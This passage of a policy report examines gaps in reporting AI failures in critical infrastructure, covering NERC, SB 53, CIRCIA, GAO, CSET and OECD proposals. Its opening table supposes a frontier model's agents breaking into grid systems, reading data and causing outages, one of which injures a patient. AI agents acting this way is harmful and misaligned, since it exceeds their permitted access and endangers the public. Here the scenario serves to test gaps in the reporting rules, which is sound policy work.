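Most cyber rules require the organisation whose systems were harmed to report the incident, but don't require a developer to report what its agents did to someone else. The table compares the operator's reporting duty under NERC's standard with the developer's under SB 53, assuming the incident involves a frontier model and a dispatch system that NERC rates as high or medium impact.

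| What the agents did | Grid operator's security report | Developer's report to California |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get in and failed | Yes, by the end of the next calendar day, if it meets the operator's criteria for an attempt | Only if the deception category applies |
| Got in and read data | Yes, within an hour | Only if the deception category applies |
| Caused an outage that hurt nobody | Yes, within an hour | Only if the deception category applies |
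| Caused an outage that injured a patient at home | Yes, within an hour | Yes, within 15 days, as a loss of control |

In the last case, a single bodily injury is enough to require a report under SB 53. An incident in which an agent changed a water plant's chemical dosing and made one customer ill would also qualify. Without an injury, the operator could be required to report within an hour while the developer was not required to report at all. Article 73 of the EU AI Act probably would not require the developer to report either, because it covers high-risk systems, and a model still under internal testing is unlikely to be one.

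The operator would have much less information to report. It would know which of its computers the agents had entered, but not which model they ran on, what instructions they had or whether they were inside other utilities too. The developer could look for all of this in its records. None of the three state laws requires the developer to tell the operator, even when it has to tell the state.

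## Where expert reviews find gaps and what they propose

Between October and December 2024, three US reviews and one government framework examined how infrastructure operators and regulators deal with AI. They found unclear reporting channels and missing risk estimates, though they drew mostly on documents and interviews, and few recorded failures were available to study. The US government has since cancelled or delayed much of the planned follow-up work. Proposals to fix the reporting gap differ mainly on who should receive reports of AI failures that no attacker caused.

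### The CSET workshop

CSET held its workshop in June 2024 with people from the federal government, industry, academia, think tanks and five infrastructure sectors. Crichton and colleagues write that there is no channel for reporting AI safety problems. They also write that participants widely agreed that sharing information about AI failures would help, but some wanted formal reporting requirements and others preferred informal channels such as the AI Incident Database.

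The workshop also found that companies often haven't decided who is responsible for AI risk. One participant called it a "hot potato" that executives pass around. For example, if a utility's demand model failed in a cold spell, the head of security might see no intruder, the head of operations a software problem, and the head of data a model that ran normally. Each would have a reason to leave reporting the failure to someone else, even if a rule clearly required a report.

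Infrastructure companies are also used to requirements they either meet or don't, while an AI model is right only with some probability. A relay that fails to trip has plainly misoperated. If a model's forecasts are usually off by 2%, it is less clear whether a 6% error one day is a failure or normal variation.

CISA was working on guidance about AI incidents at the time, but the playbook it published in January 2025 is about cybersecurity. President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan recommends building federal capacity to respond to AI incidents. In their review of nine safety-critical industries, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim conclude that this recommendation is also mostly about security. The federal government still seems not to have settled where other AI failures should be reported.

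### Are the nuclear rules flexible enough?

The NRC began assessing how its rules apply to AI in June 2023. The resulting report, which Nuclear Engineering International attributes to the Southwest Research Institute, came out in October 2024. According to Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, its aims were to assess how well the existing rules handle AI and to find where the NRC might need new or updated regulations, guidance or procedures.

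Dennis, a data scientist at the agency, had already summarised the result in Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025), saying that the current regulations "are fairly flexible enough to adapt to artificial intelligence".

That seems broadly right for incident reporting, because the loss of a reactor's cooling pumps is equally reportable whether the cause is a drifting model or a worn bearing.

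The NRC held a public workshop on the possible gaps in September 2025 and published an AI strategic plan five days later. In May 2026 it was looking for a contractor to map the cybersecurity risks of AI at reactors and find gaps in the agency's guidance, according to Washington Technology's *NRC seeks research foundation for AI regulation in nuclear plants* (2026).

The Fierce Network opinion piece *Unregulated nuclear AI is here* complains that the NRC still has no AI-specific rules. This objection applies more to how the NRC approves AI than to how it learns of failures, because its safety reporting rules mostly work without mentioning AI.

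### A framework that lists failures beside attacks

In December 2023, CISA gave federal agencies a list of three kinds of AI risk to infrastructure: attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in AI design and implementation. The last kind includes poor planning or execution that makes a system malfunction or behave in unintended ways. The Department of Homeland Security used the same three categories in its November 2024 framework on who should do what to keep infrastructure AI safe and secure.

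US policy therefore recognised benign AI failures as a separate risk, which CIRCIA does not. But the framework was voluntary, as Biometric Update's *DHS releases framework for the use of AI in critical infrastructure* reports, so it did not require anyone to report a failure. DHS wrote it with guidance from an AI safety board that President Biden had ordered the department to create. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

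### Seventeen risk assessments with almost no likelihoods

The same order required federal agencies to assess AI risks in the infrastructure sectors they oversee. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked all 17 assessments against six activities it considered essential. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that none fully covered all six.

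| Activity | Assessments that fully covered it | Main shortcoming |
|---|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 | Two left out details, such as sources |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 | None |
| Identify potential risks | 0 | Only one gave any likelihoods |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 | None measured both likelihood and harm |
| Identify ways to reduce risk | 16 | One did not do this |
| Match those measures to risks | 0 | Seven did it partly and ten not at all |

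The agencies said that 90 days was too short and that they lacked data on how the sectors use AI and what goes wrong. CISA officials warned that historical data might stay scarce. Without reports of benign failures, nobody can estimate how often they happen, and without that estimate it is hard to argue that operators should have to report them.

GAO also tends to describe risk in terms of attacks. It defines likelihood as the probability that a threat can exploit a vulnerability, and its online summary refers to how much harm "an attack could cause". An agency that took this literally might estimate the chance that someone hacks a dispatch model but leave out the chance that its output is wrong for other reasons.

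The department accepted GAO's recommendation to improve its guidance and planned to finish by 31 March 2025. President Trump revoked the order less than two weeks before the second round of assessments was due. In March 2025, another order led to a pause in carrying out the national memorandum on infrastructure security. As of February 2026, GAO listed the recommendation as open, with a new target date of 31 March 2027.

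GAO's review is good evidence that the assessments were incomplete, but it did not test whether they were accurate. An agency could have covered all six activities and still guessed the likelihoods. The other reviews relied on a workshop or a reading of the rules, neither of which can show how many failures go unreported or whether another reporting system would catch them.

### Widening cyber reporting to every cause

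One proposal is to keep the existing cyber channels but drop the requirement for an attacker. Joe Weiss argues for a single definition of a cyber incident that doesn't require one, and NIS2 already comes close to this.

Crichton and colleagues set out the case for voluntary reporting, in which the industry centres that share cyber warnings, such as the E-ISAC for electricity, could also take reports of wrong outputs and other model failures. This would cost less than building new centres and give analysts a fuller picture, and nobody would have to decide first whether a problem was one of safety or security. However, separate centres could give more tailored information, limit the volume of reports and let the existing centres concentrate on attackers.

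Report volume is less of a problem for outages than it sounds. NERC counted only 16 reports in the first four years of the current CIP-008 standard, or four a year, according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*. Weiss's count of control-centre failures averages about 30 a year. Sending all of those to the E-ISAC as well would multiply its mandatory reports by eight or nine, but the total would still be fewer than one a week.

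The result is similar for European telecoms. A rule limited to attacks would have excluded more than 90% of the 188 reports in 2024, but the total averaged only about seven reports per EU country.

Near misses, however, may be too common for each to get its own report. If 100 utilities each reported one rejected AI recommendation a week, the centre would receive 5,200 reports a year and could easily miss a real attack among them. Operators could instead send regular totals, as US railways do for positive train control, and write individual reports only for errors that nearly caused an outage.

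Cyber analysts may also lack the skills to assess these failures. They can trace an intruder through a network, but they may not be able to tell whether a demand model failed because heat pumps changed electricity use or because its temperature feed was wrong. A cyber centre that took these reports would need to hire people who understand grids and models, or pass the reports on.

### How heavy is the reporting burden?

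Utilities and banks would have to write the extra reports, and many say they already write too many. In July 2026, GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* counted 117 federal cybersecurity regulations from 37 agencies. Of these, 80 had the same kind of reporting requirement as at least one other regulation.

That figure overstates how often companies must report the same incident, because "reporting" here also includes tasks such as filing a cybersecurity plan. Ampyx Cyber notes that only two of the 19 regulations GAO lists under energy, CIP-008 and the Department of Energy's form, require incident reports. An energy company may still owe reports under rules that GAO lists elsewhere, such as TSA's directives for pipelines.

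A March 2026 GAO report, also called *Cybersecurity Regulations*, summarises a panel GAO held with company representatives, one from each of seven sectors. One of them asked, "Do I focus on compliance, or do I focus on securing my infrastructure?" Several said that reporting to multiple agencies takes time away from responding to the incident.

Another panel, in July 2026, had two participants each from energy, finance and healthcare. They said conflicting and redundant rules made their jobs much harder, according to *GAO report spotlights industry's concerns about overlapping cybersecurity regulations* (Geller, 2026). Financial participants gave the example of a credit union that would have to report a single incident to its own regulator within 72 hours, to CISA within 24 to 72 hours under the CIRCIA proposal, and to investors within four business days if the SEC's rules applied. Each rule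 defines a reportable incident differently.

These complaints are credible because they come from people who deal with the rules, but they are weak evidence of how large the burden is. The July panel lasted three hours, and GAO chose its six participants from organisations that had already commented on federal cyber rules. The two energy participants represented associations of investor-owned utilities and competitive power suppliers, so nobody spoke for municipal or cooperative utilities. GAO's summary can also use "a few" to refer to a single participant.

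The panels also discussed cyber regulations, so they don't show how burdensome it would be to report a benign AI failure. Participants mostly objected to having different deadlines, definitions and forms for the same event. An all-hazards rule would require operators to report more events, but each report could take less work if one form replaced several and operators could file before establishing the cause. Electric utilities already have a small example of a shared form, since they can use the Department of Energy's form for CIP-008 reports too.

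Pearl (2026), in *AI Can (Mostly) Solve Cyber Regulatory Harmonization and Efficiency*, argues instead that AI can now do so much compliance work that fixing inefficient rules has never mattered less. This is plausible for copying the same facts onto four forms, but AI helps less with finding out why a model failed, which takes engineers' time even when AI fills in the form.

The White House made simpler cyber rules a priority in its March 2026 strategy, but GAO considers progress limited so far. The law firm Wiley's *GAO Confirms Cyber Reporting Burdens as CIRCIA Rules Loom* attributes this to delays, pauses and inactivity across several initiatives. A proposal for another reporting duty in the United States will therefore probably meet resistance, even if the duty is a good one.

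### Leaving AI failures to safety regulators

Safety and reliability regulators already receive reports of blackouts, derailments and reactor shutdowns, whatever the cause. They know the equipment and don't need a definition of AI. The NRC's conclusion that its rules can adapt in effect supports relying on these regulators.

The main objection is that many of these regulators hear about a failure only after it has done harm, so version B of the cold-spell example, where a human overrides the model in time, would usually go unreported. The EU's aviation rules show that safety regulators can also collect reports of near misses. Extending this to other sectors would require changing each sector's rules separately, and the NRC has considered reducing its reporting requirements instead.

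A regulator that sees only one sector can also miss a pattern across sectors. Suppose a vendor sells versions of the same forecasting model to a power grid, a gas network and a water company, and all three versions perform badly in the same cold week. Each sector's regulator might record one unusual event and attribute it to the weather.

Crichton and colleagues recommend a central body to analyse AI safety and security information from all sectors. They suggest housing it in a National Critical Infrastructure Observatory, which the president's science advisers had proposed. The body could work with the existing regulators if they recorded which model was involved and passed the information on.

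### Creating a separate system for AI incidents

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued in 2024 for a UK system for reporting AI incidents. Wei and Heim consider how a US system could work, using lessons from nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They define an incident as an event that caused harm or could have, which includes near misses and does not require an attacker.

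Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely both help an industry learn and hold companies responsible, because people who expect a fine have a reason to keep quiet. In version B, the control-room operator who rejected the forecast would probably speak more freely to a body that could not penalise the utility.

They also recommend collecting reports from several groups of people. The Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups, including pilots, technicians and air traffic controllers. One study estimated that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reached the agency's reporting systems. Most reports came through one system, but air traffic staff supplied 7% of them and added information to another 7%. In an AI failure, the vendor may know which model version was running, the utility may know how many customers lost power,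 and the shift engineer may know what was on the screen.

The bird-strike figure is useful because it measures how well a reporting system catches incidents. Much of the other evidence describes how reporting systems are designed, and a design that works for aircraft may not work for software that changes every month. Wei and Heim also limit their proposals to general-purpose AI, such as large language models, so a system with the same scope might not cover a specialised dispatch model.

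A separate system would add to the duplicate reports that companies already complain about. In version A, a US utility would have to report the outage to the Department of Energy and the model error to the AI body. Wei and Heim mention a common reporting standard for government, industry and non-profits to help information move between systems, but someone would still have to get all three groups to adopt it.

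The operator would also have to decide whether the software that failed was AI. A utility might forecast demand with a three-input formula, a 50-input statistical model or a large neural network, and any of these could make the same mistake on the same cold day. Cloudflare's 2025 outage would be hard to classify because an oversized file for a machine-learning model crashed ordinary software. The software that stopped UK flight planning in 2023 was not AI, but AI operators should learn from failures like this one, in which an update lost a safety check.

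A rule that applies only to AI replaces one threshold question, whether there was an attacker, with another, whether AI was involved. If operators instead answer the AI question on a form they must file anyway, a wrong answer would make the statistics less accurate, but the incident would still be reported.

### Adding security questions only when needed

*When it comes to AI incidents*, the post on the OECD's AI policy site, offers two ways for the OECD's common framework for reporting AI incidents to deal with attacks. The framework, which the standards bodies ETSI and ISO are considering as a basis for their own work, could leave security incidents out or add an extension with extra questions for them. The post leans towards the extension because it suits the framework's flexible design.

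Security teams need to know how easily an attacker could repeat an incident, how many people know about the weakness and which other products share it. For an ordinary malfunction, these questions are mostly a distraction, and the post warns that they can hide the information that matters.

Leaving out security incidents would bring back the cause test. In version D, where the cause is unknown on the first day, the operator would have to guess which system to use. With an extension, the operator could immediately send the basic facts, such as the time, the size of the outage and the software involved, and answer the security questions if it later found signs of tampering.

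The operator would still need to know when to open the extension. The post's examples are either accidents or intentional acts by an attacker. The break-in at Hugging Face fits neither category, so opening the extension should depend on whether something entered or altered a system without permission, not on whether a person meant to do harm.

The OECD framework is voluntary, so most infrastructure operators would probably see the extension only if a regulator added it to a form they already have to file.
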